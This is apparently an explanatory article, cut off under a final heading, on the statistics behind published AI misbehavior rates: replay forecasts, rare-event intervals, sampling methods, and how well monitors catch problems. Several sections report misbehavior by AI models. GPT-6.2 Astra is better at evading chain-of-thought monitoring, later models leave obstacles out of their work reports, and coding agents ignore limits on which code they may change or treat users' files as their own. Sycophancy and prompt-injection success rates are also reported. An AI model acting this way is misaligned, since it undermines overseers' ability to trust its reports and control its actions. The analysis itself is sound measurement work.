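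The replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is less useful than it could be because developers don't know in advance which rates will change that much.

Across the paper's 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. But fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare in every model, so even a forecast of no change would probably show a high correlation.

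The researchers first preregistered their forecasts and tests on March 6, 2026, which means they filed them publicly before seeing the results. After GPT-5.4's release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors. The paper reports the results at each stage.

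| Stage | Categories won against the previous model's rate | Categories won against hard-case estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised forecasts of April 20 | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here, p is the probability of an average score at least this favorable to the replay if neither method were really better.

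One error was in the estimates from the hard-case tests. The other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both had favored the replay, so correcting them weakened the result. The researchers say that even the final p of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

Sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism account for nearly all of that remaining advantage. GPT-5.4 had a perfect hard-case score in the last two categories, which led to estimates of 0.7 and 0.1 per 100,000 turns, but the measured rates were 11.4 and 4.6.

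### Chance in rare events

A rate of a few responses per 100,000 is based on very few cases, even in a sample of hundreds of thousands. If each of N responses is flagged independently with the same probability p, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution with mean N × p and variance N × p × (1 − p). When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the variance nearly equals the mean. The binomial is then very close to a Poisson distribution, which is simpler because it depends only on the expected number of cases.

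The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the relative uncertainty is roughly:

relative standard error = 1 / √(number of cases found)

The precision thus depends on how many cases the grader finds. A hundred cases give a relative error of about 10%, whether they come from 10,000 responses or from a million. For small counts, the 95% interval is noticeably lopsided:

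| Cases found | 95% interval for the expected number | Rate per 100,000 if the sample is 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| 26 | 17.0 to 38.1 | 2.4 to 5.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 12 to 17 |
| 1,000 | 939 to 1,064 | 134 to 152 |

The row for zero cases uses the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases among n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3 / n, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit.

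For example, the GPT-5.4 card lists a compliance rate of 100.0000% for GPT-5.2 on extremism, which means that the grader flagged nothing. If OpenAI graded 100,000 responses, the true violation rate could still have been as high as 3 per 100,000. The later paper puts it at 0.8 per 100,000.

### Did unsafe self-harm responses really become rarer?

The rate fell from 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 3.7 for GPT-5.4. Given the paper's sample sizes, these rates correspond to about 10 cases in 200,000 responses and about 26 in 700,000. The 95% intervals are 2.4 to 9.2 and 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, so the GPT-5.4 interval lies within the GPT-5.2 interval.

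If both models had the same rate, GPT-5.2 would be expected to have 8 of the 36 cases, because it supplied two ninths of the responses. It had 10, and a binomial calculation shows that chance alone would produce 10 or more about 27% of the time. The fall may be real, but these data are also consistent with no change.

The sample sizes are approximate, and some rates must come from larger samples. For example, GPT-5's extremism rate is 0.1 per 100,000, but a single case among 200,000 responses would give a rate of 0.5. Even if the GPT-5.2 sample were as large as the GPT-5.4 one, with about 35 cases for GPT-5.2 and 26 for GPT-5.4, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about 15% of the time. Detecting a fall of this size with 80% power would require around 4 million responses from each model.

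Other changes are far too large to be chance. At the same sample sizes, hate cases rose from about 36 to about 273. If the rates had been equal, GPT-5.2 would have had about 69 of the 309 cases.

Extremism is somewhere in between. It had the largest relative increase of any category between these two models, from 0.8 to 4.6, but the 0.8 corresponds to only about two cases. If the models had the same underlying rate, GPT-5.2 would have so few cases only about 1% of the time. That is slightly weaker evidence than it appears if extremism is singled out as the most striking of 20 categories.

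### Changes from week to week

Variation over time, as well as sampling error, is a reason to be careful about small differences between models. Williams and colleagues also calculated weekly rates for the three earlier models. In the typical category, the rate for one model often varied more during its own deployment than it changed from that model to the next. In the most variable quarter of categories, the change between models was larger.

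Users ask for different things at different times of year, and OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during each deployment. The researchers conclude that replaying only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts than the longer periods they used.

Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. The GPT-5.2 sample spans about seven weeks, so an average week has around 27,000 conversations and only one or two unsafe self-harm responses. A rate based on so few cases can easily double or fall to zero the next week. An average week would have about 70 cases of fabricated facts, so a large swing in that rate would be much more likely to reflect a change in the traffic or the model.

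### Several turns from one user

The intervals above assume that responses are independent, which they aren't if the same person appears in the sample repeatedly. Someone who spends an evening trying to get the model to write abusive messages may receive dozens of similar responses, all flagged. Those flags provide less evidence about how the model treats users in general than the same number of flags from different people.

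For a sample with about m responses from each user, the usual correction multiplies the variance by:

1 + (m − 1) × correlation between responses to the same user

With one response per user, the variance is unchanged. With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, so the interval is 1.7 times as wide.

The interval also widens when rare cases come in groups. If the 26 unsafe self-harm responses came from 13 people with two each, there would be only 13 independent cases, and the interval would run from 2.0 to 6.4 per 100,000 instead of 2.4 to 5.4.

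The correction is probably small for the GPT-5.4 rates, because the researchers drew single turns at random from a very large amount of traffic and would rarely have drawn the same person many times. It would be much larger if a developer picked a few thousand users and graded every turn in their conversations.

### The smallest rate the audit could detect

The researchers also preregistered the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, each could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times:

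P(fewer than 10 cases among 700,000 responses) ≤ 0.05 / 10

This requires an expected count of about 20 cases, or 2.86 per 100,000 turns. The audit found nothing new in the GPT-5.4 traffic.

That threshold is about seven times the rule-of-three limit for 700,000 responses, because a single odd response is easy to overlook. A new behavior as rare as GPT-5.4's statements about being tested (2.2 per 100,000) would fall below it. A behavior just under the threshold would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion responses.

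The threshold also depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a kind of behavior that occurs ten times. The only direct evidence for this is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking. If a new behavior had to occur 100 times before the audit detected it, the threshold would be about 18 per 100,000 turns.

Very rare failures are unlikely to appear in a simulation. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

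A larger sample also doesn't help with failures that old conversations can't trigger. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures, and a replay that generates one response at a time might also miss them.

### Finding rare cases and weighting them back

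When unsafe responses are this rare, almost all the responses graded in a random sample are harmless. A developer can instead grade a larger share of the responses that look suspicious, then correct for the oversampling. If the developer divides the responses into groups and samples each group at a different rate, the method is called stratified sampling.

Suppose 370 of 10 million responses are unsafe, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. A fast classifier marks 100,000 responses as suspicious, including 300 of the 370 unsafe ones. The developer can grade only 100,000 responses with a slower, more accurate model. A random sample of that size would contain about four unsafe responses. If the developer instead grades 50,000 of the suspicious responses and 50,000 of the others, it will find about 150.

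The raw share of unsafe responses in this sample is 150 per 100,000, forty times the true rate. To recover the rate, the developer has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

rate = 1% × unsafe share of the suspicious sample + 99% × unsafe share of the other sample

The suspicious sample contributes 1% × 0.3%, or 3.0 per 100,000. The other sample will most likely contain no unsafe responses, leaving the estimate at 3.0, which is a little too low. If it contains one, that response represents 198 others like it and raises the estimate to 5.0.

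The method gives the developer 150 examples to study. Compared with the random sample, it raises the lower limit from 1 to about 2.5 per 100,000, but lowers the upper limit only from 10 to around 9. The upper limit stays high because finding no misbehavior in 50,000 ordinary-looking responses is still consistent, by the rule of three, with 6 per 100,000 among them. To lower it substantially, the developer would have to grade many more of these responses or use a classifier that misses so few cases that much of the traffic can safely be treated as harmless.

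OpenAI's tool for the first part of this is LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). It combines logistic classifiers, which need little compute, with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluation. The word "recursively" suggests that the cases found in one round help train the classifier for the next. Without the weighting step, a failure rate on data chosen this way would be another score on hard cases.

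Importance sampling works on the model instead of the conversations. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful responses far more often. In importance sampling, each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

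Angell and colleagues could use 500 responses to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a response is harmful. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

Their method estimates the risk for a given prompt, so a rate for ChatGPT would also need prompts that represent its traffic. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) comes closer to what a production rate requires because it covers a whole distribution of prompts, but it estimates the probability of a single output token. A full response that reinforces a delusion is much harder to define. Williams and colleagues list stratified sampling as future work, so their published rates come from plain random samples.

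### Estimates for later models

OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. From these, it estimated that its grader would flag about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns for harassment, or 56 per 100,000. This is below the 63.4 measured for GPT-5.4 but above both forecasts made for GPT-5.4. Those forecasts were too low by 17 and 27 per 100,000, so the new estimate is no evidence that GPT-5.5 produces less harassment.

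In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges that some estimates have significant biases. Fabricated facts also appeared to increase in the replay, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal information causes false positives. That seems plausible, since a correct detail could look invented once the process removes the text that supported it.

The forecast rate of disallowed mental health responses for GPT-5.6 is 0.02%, or 20 per 100,000 turns, about four times the 5.2 measured for GPT-5.4. The responses may have become worse, but a broader definition or a different grader could also explain the increase.

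Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation for GPT-6 Astra that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. By the rule of three, a behavior that never appeared in that many tasks could still occur in up to one task in 18,000. A few days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Its two versions are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they ran into when they report on their work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). This resembles the category of misrepresenting work completion, but the comparison comes from OpenAI's alignment evaluations and doesn't give a rate per 100,000 chat responses.

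The larger version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed more signs of recognizing tests, which makes replayed conversations more useful. But OpenAI reports, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The graders for fabricated facts and the other misleading behaviors read the chain of thought, so both the forecast and the measured rate could fall without such a model becoming more honest.

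## Anthropic's rates for emotional support and user disempowerment

OpenAI grades single responses to get its rates per 100,000 turns. Anthropic grades whole conversations in its studies of Claude.ai, its chat service, and some of these run to hundreds of messages. For the same behavior, a rate per conversation will usually be higher than a rate per response, because one bad response can be enough for the whole conversation to count.

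Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports how often people bring emotional or personal needs to Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or choices. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in conversations where users ask what they should do.

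| Property | Sample from Claude.ai | Denominator | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective conversation | 4.5 million conversations, April 6–18, 2025, Free and Pro accounts | All sampled conversations | 2.9% |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 1.5 million conversations, December 12–19, 2025, consumer accounts | All sampled conversations | 0.076% |
| Sycophantic guidance | 1 million conversations, March and April 2026, reduced to 639,000 from unique users | About 38,000 conversations seeking personal guidance | 9% |

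None of these rates covers coding agents, which Anthropic monitors separately.

### Emotional support in 2.9% of conversations

Anthropic defines affective conversations as personal exchanges with Claude driven by emotional or psychological needs. These include interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Most affective conversations were about advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, so using the 2.9% rate for affective conversations as the rate of AI companionship would overstate it more than fivefold. The 2.9% is also not comparable to OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users with signs of emotional attachment, which is a share of users, not conversations, and measures a much narrower behavior.

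Anthropic excluded from its count of affective conversations those meant to create content, such as stories or cover letters, and roleplay with fewer than four user messages. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the full sample as 4,459,238 conversations. The 131,484 affective conversations are 2.9% of that sample, so the denominator still includes the excluded conversations.

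To validate the classifier, three people labeled 100 conversations that users had chosen to share. Claude's label for the type of conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time. Some mismatches wouldn't affect the 2.9% figure, such as a person choosing "coaching" where Claude chose "interpersonal advice". But raw agreement is a poor measure of precision for a property this rare.

Anthropic also checked whether a few heavy users produced the result. In each category, the sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user. This is weaker evidence against heavy users than it seems, because a random sample seldom includes the same person twice. If the sample were 1% of traffic, and every affective conversation came from people who had 20 of them in those two weeks, the sample would still average only about 1.1 per user.

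In most types of affective conversation, users' last three messages were slightly more positive than their first three. Anthropic points out that people may describe a problem first and discuss it in more neutral language later. The result covers only how people wrote during one conversation, so they may not have felt any better afterward.

### Severity levels of disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so they mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They rated the potential for each outcome as none, mild, moderate or severe.

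In its post about the paper, Anthropic gives the example of a user with generic symptoms who worries about having a rare disease. The reality distortion potential is "none" if Claude explains that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats. Under the paper's criteria for the levels in between, leaving a mistaken statistic about the disease uncorrected would be mild, and validating a questionable belief about it would be moderate.

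The severe rating applies even if the user doesn't believe Claude and sees a doctor anyway.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The headline rate depends heavily on which severity levels are counted. Severe reality distortion potential occurs in 0.076% of conversations, but including the mild and moderate levels raises the rate to about 2.2%. Action distortion is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the mild and moderate levels.

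"Severe" can also sound worse than the criteria require. In its post, Anthropic describes severe potential as a state in which the person's autonomous judgment is "fundamentally compromised". One overconfident diagnosis meets the criteria but hardly fits that description. Fabricated information also counts as severe, so the 0.076% is not the share of conversations in which Claude encouraged a delusion.

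The levels for reality distortion depend mostly on what Claude wrote, while those for value judgments and actions depend mostly on how much the user delegated to it. A better model might therefore reduce the rate of reality distortion quickly but have less effect on the other two rates.

Rates also vary by topic. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper's text, or about 9.5% according to the chart in Anthropic's post. The rate was close to zero for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. If half the software conversations moved to another product and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise by about a quarter.

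Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, of which 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential. They chose that volume with ChatGPT's size in mind, but they expect rates to vary substantially between providers, so the 76,000 is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

### Vulnerable users and suicide

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that may make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves: vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and authority projection, in which the user treats the AI as a superior. Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about 1 in 330 conversations.

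This rate is the closest in the paper to a crisis rate. Quoting it as a rate of suicidal users would be wrong, because it covers acute crises of any kind, including abuse and financial collapse, and most conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability contained no explicit sign of self-harm.

In a December 2025 statement on user well-being, Anthropic describes a classifier that looks for suicide and self-harm in Claude.ai conversations and triggers a banner with sources of help. The statement gives no figure for how often the banner appears, and such a figure would not measure the share of users at risk, because the classifier also flags fiction about suicide.

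The statement gives test scores instead:

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1, appropriate responses | Opus 4.5, appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations from older models | 36% | 91% |

The two models score almost the same on single messages, but the longer tests show a large improvement. In the last test, the model has to continue conversations that an older model sometimes handled badly. As with OpenAI's hard cases, a 9% failure rate on this test doesn't mean that Claude fails 9% of suicidal users.

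### Signs that distortion occurred

In conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of *actualized* disempowerment, meaning that the user's beliefs or actions had become distorted. One sign was adopting a false belief and acting on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. Another was sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me".

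Signs of actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actualized action distortion in 0.018%. The 0.048% includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for reality distortion, so dividing it by the 0.076% with severe potential does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and about 720 of them, or one in ten, showed signs that it was actualized. For action distortion, the share was about one in fifty.

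Sharma and colleagues think these rates are likely lower bounds, because many people never return to tell Claude what happened. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but some of the counted cases could also be false alarms. The classifier's only evidence is the user's account, which may not show whether a belief is false or whether the user held it before the conversation. Someone may also regret a message because it led to a rejection, even though it expressed exactly what they felt.

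The researchers found no actualized value judgment distortion in the December sample, but they found some in a separate set of conversations that users had rated. The zero therefore reflects how seldom people mention such a change and doesn't rule out that it happens.

### How Clio works

Both Sharma and colleagues and the 2025 study used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without staff reading them. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. The disempowerment study used it as follows:

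1. The researchers drew a random sample of conversations.
2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the remaining conversations and rated the severity of each kind of potential and each amplifying factor.
4. Opus wrote a structured summary of the relevant behavior in each conversation.
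5. Software turned each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped the summaries whose numbers were close together.
6. A language model described each group without quoting users verbatim.

Staff see the group descriptions and counts. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, so a description can't identify anyone.

*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, tested it on a synthetic dataset with known topics, and the tool reconstructed their distribution with 94% accuracy. This is reassuring for broad topics, but judging whether a user's story of persecution is a delusion is much harder. The paper also reports that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the resulting groups. In 2026, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from a later set of results and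 failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

### What reviewers miss without the text

Because of this privacy, nobody can estimate precision by reading a sample of the roughly 1,140 conversations behind the 0.076%. For its 2025 and 2026 studies, Anthropic instead checked its classifiers on conversations that users had agreed to share, which may differ from the rest.

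The results for authority projection suggest that such a reading would find wrong flags. In the second most common pattern, the user dominated the AI and made it call them "Master" or a similar title, which is the reverse of what the classifier was meant to detect. Another 15 to 20 cases involved phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" in code or in Claude's own responses. The group descriptions revealed these patterns, but they can't show how many of the other flags are wrong.

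The wording of a question can cause errors as well. Anthropic gives the example of asking, for every conversation, how the user feels about running. Claude might then conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running. In a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic removed the results of one question because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had made the descriptions misleading. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude traffic.

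Anthropic also warns that group descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because Claude's instructions favor descriptions that name harmful behavior clearly. This affects the paper's vivid accounts of users more than its rates, because the rates come from Opus's severity ratings, which include "none" as an option.

### How screening changes the final rate

Opus can't correct a mistake by the screening model, because it never sees the conversations that were dropped. The recall of the whole process is therefore a product:

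overall recall = recall of the screen × recall of the classifier on cases that pass the screen

If the screen keeps 900 of 1,000 real cases and the classifier flags 80% of those, or 720, overall recall is 72%.

Sharma and colleagues report that their screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe disempowerment potential or amplifying factor. Their counts fit a denominator of all 1.5 million conversations, so those the screen dropped count as having no potential. If every severe flag were correct and the screen were the only source of misses, the true rate of severe reality distortion potential would be about 0.084%. With an overall recall of 72%, it would be 0.106%, slightly above the "fewer than one in a thousand" in the paper's abstract.

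Multiplying the two recalls works only if the second is measured on cases that passed the screen. Suppose a developer tests both models on the same full set of cases and finds a recall of 90% for the screen and 80% for the classifier. Overall recall could then be anywhere from 70%, if the two models miss entirely different cases, to 80%, if the classifier would also have missed every case that the screen drops.

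Screening also reduces false positives, because a harmless conversation is counted only if the screen passes it and the classifier then flags it. If the screen passes 20% of harmless conversations and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.02%. For a property this rare, that benefit can outweigh the lost recall.

For the second stage, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would pass it on any dataset with fewer than 5% severe cases. A moderate conversation rated "severe" also counts as a success. If 0.4% of conversations were moderate and Opus rated a tenth of them severe, those errors would make up more than half of the published 0.076%.

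These possible errors are much larger than the sampling error. With about 1,140 cases, the 95% interval for the 0.076% rate is roughly 0.072% to 0.080% if every rating is correct.

### A rising trend in rated conversations

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They used the same classifier and instructions for every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise.

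The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rates climbed over several months, which suggests the new models were not the only cause. Conversations about high-risk topics such as relationships became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving feedback.

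Better models could also raise the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential by reducing other complaints. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model cuts those complaints to 200, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 7.1%, though the number stays at 50. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and their data don't establish a rise in ordinary traffic.

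Approval ratings don't help identify harmful conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those with signs of actualized reality distortion. Those with actualized action distortion had a lower share, partly because regret is one of the signs that define the category.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

The 2026 measurement counts a different behavior in a different sample, so it doesn't extend this trend. Anthropic looked for conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found 37,657, about 6% of the 639,000 conversations left after filtering for unique users. Without that filter, frequent Claude users would have influenced the result more.

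Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these guidance conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them, or about 0.5% of the 639,000. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Sycophancy was twice as common when the user pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%. Anthropic attributes this to Claude finding it harder to stay neutral under pressure. That is plausible, but the grader's criteria also include whether Claude maintains its position when challenged, which Claude can fail to do only if the user pushes back.

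Anthropic used these findings to create training data for Claude Opus 4.7. In a stress test where the models continued conversations that earlier versions had handled sycophantically, Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models.

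## Flagged actions by coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, often without anyone checking each step, whereas a chat user can read each response before acting on it. A typical run can involve hundreds of these steps, known as tool calls or actions, according to Williams and colleagues. Published rates for agents use several units, including completions (single model outputs), turns and whole transcripts, so the same behavior can look hundreds of times rarer in one unit than in another.

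### From actions to tasks

If an agent misbehaves with the same small probability p at each action, independently each time, the chance that a task of n actions contains at least one case is:

share of tasks affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Actions in the task | Share of tasks affected, at 1 case per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 30 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 3.0% |

Someone who gives an agent twenty 300-action tasks a week would have about a 6% chance of at least one case that week.

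A new model can therefore misbehave less often per action but more often per task. If it misbehaves half as often per action but people give it tasks four times as long, the share of tasks with misbehavior roughly doubles. Anthropic makes a related point in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model it shared with only a limited group of outside users. The company compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder and more remote climbs.

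The formula overstates the share of tasks affected when failures are concentrated in some tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts and at least once in 13 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios. A similar test of computer use had roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario out of 14.

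The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. With an extra safeguard, the share of coding attacks that succeeded for Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

### OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks

OpenAI monitors its employees' use of coding agents after the fact. For the GPT-5.5 card, it also estimated rates by replaying recent internal coding trajectories, extending the simulation method it uses for chats. The trajectories came from GPT-5.4 Thinking and a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continued from the same points, and a monitor labeled the final turn with a category of misalignment and a severity from 0 to 4. A turn covers the agent's work in response to one message, so it can include many tool calls.

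The monitor rated 0.01% of turns at level 3 for both models and none at level 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, but nearly all of the misalignment was low-severity.

Both models' level 3 rates are reported as 0.01%, but with rounding each could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%. One model's rate could therefore be nearly three times the other's. OpenAI's description also omits the number of turns. If each model had 120,000 turns, 0.01% would be 12 cases, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 17 per 100,000. The other model would need about 25 cases before the difference was clearly more than chance. Level 4 behavior could still occur in up to one turn in 40,000 without appearing in a sample of that size.

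Unlike o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the two models in this comparison continued the same trajectories, so a difference in what users asked for can't explain a difference in their rates.

To explain the differences, OpenAI grouped the flagged trajectories by the user's situation and the agent's harmful action. After human review, these groups covered 86.4% of the flags. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. An agent that mistakes the user's files for its own may delete them during a cleanup.

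OpenAI regards the results as an additional signal about risk inside the company and not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

### Simulated tools

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's actions change the systems it works on. If a developer let an unreleased model act on live systems, the evaluation could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Rebuilding those systems exactly as they were is often impractical.

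Williams and colleagues had a second language model, based on GPT-5.4, write the responses that the tools would have given. They provided this simulator with four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that an identical tool call could receive an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations
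- read-only access to network services

The original trajectory also helps reproduce unexpected tool failures, such as a brief service outage. These failures affect the rates because they often lead to misaligned behavior. The trajectory is less useful when the new model takes a very different path.

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 trajectories in which OpenAI employees used Codex. They sampled uniformly from the trajectories for which they had the complete state of the code, so the results may not apply to work where OpenAI could not reconstruct that state.

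The realism test showed another model, based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation in random order and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports a slightly weaker result, with the real continuation chosen 52.5% of the time.

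A score near 50% shows that this judge could seldom tell the difference, although a better judge might. It is also a poor measure of rare events. If 99% of simulated continuations were perfect and the judge recognized the other 1% every time, it would choose the simulation 49.5% of the time, which is the published result. But 1% of continuations is a hundred times the 0.01% of turns that OpenAI's monitor rated at level 3. If the flawed continuations were mostly those in which a tool should have failed, the simulation could miss much of the serious misbehavior and still look realistic.

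When GPT-5.4 replayed its own trajectories with simulated tools, the rates in each category were similar to those in real internal use. This more direct check is better evidence than the judge's choices, at least for categories with enough cases to compare.

### How much the monitor detects

OpenAI tested its monitor on two test sets and found recall of 100.0% on OAI-repo-sabotage and 99.1% on BashArena. OpenAI also tested the monitor on transcripts of real internal use that the company had labeled by severity.

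| Labeled transcripts | Number | Rated level 3 or higher | Rated level 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 21 | 97.6% | Not given |
| Borderline level 3 | 63 | 69% | 98.2% |

The monitor classified each transcript ten times, so 97.6% on the level 3 set means about 205 correct answers in 210 attempts. The repetition shows how consistent the monitor is on the set's 21 transcripts, but it doesn't make the sample larger. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could have a recall as low as 87% on similar transcripts, at 95% confidence.

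OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the transcripts. If it found most of them because the monitor had flagged them, the set would contain few of the cases the monitor tends to miss, and the measured recall would be too high.

A severity rate depends heavily on how the developer classifies borderline cases. If ordinary traffic had three borderline cases for every clear one, as this dataset does, and all of them should count as level 3, the monitor's overall recall would be about 76%. With no false alarms, a flagged rate of 0.01% would then mean a true rate of about 0.013%. But reasonable reviewers might put many borderline cases at level 2, and recall doesn't measure how many level 3 flags were false alarms.

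Humans mainly review transcripts that the monitor puts at level 3 or 4. At a rate of 0.01%, they would have about 100 to read per million turns. This makes human review practical, but a serious case that the monitor puts at level 2 may never reach a person.

The monitor is more likely to underrate a kind of misbehavior that nobody has described to it. To measure this, OpenAI removed each category from the monitor's instructions in turn and ran it again on the labeled examples. The monitor still put 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. If a new kind of serious misbehavior occurred in 10 of every 100,000 turns, the published level 3 rate would probably include fewer than five of those cases. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that would escalate unusual cases at levels 1 and 2.

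### Anthropic's upper limits

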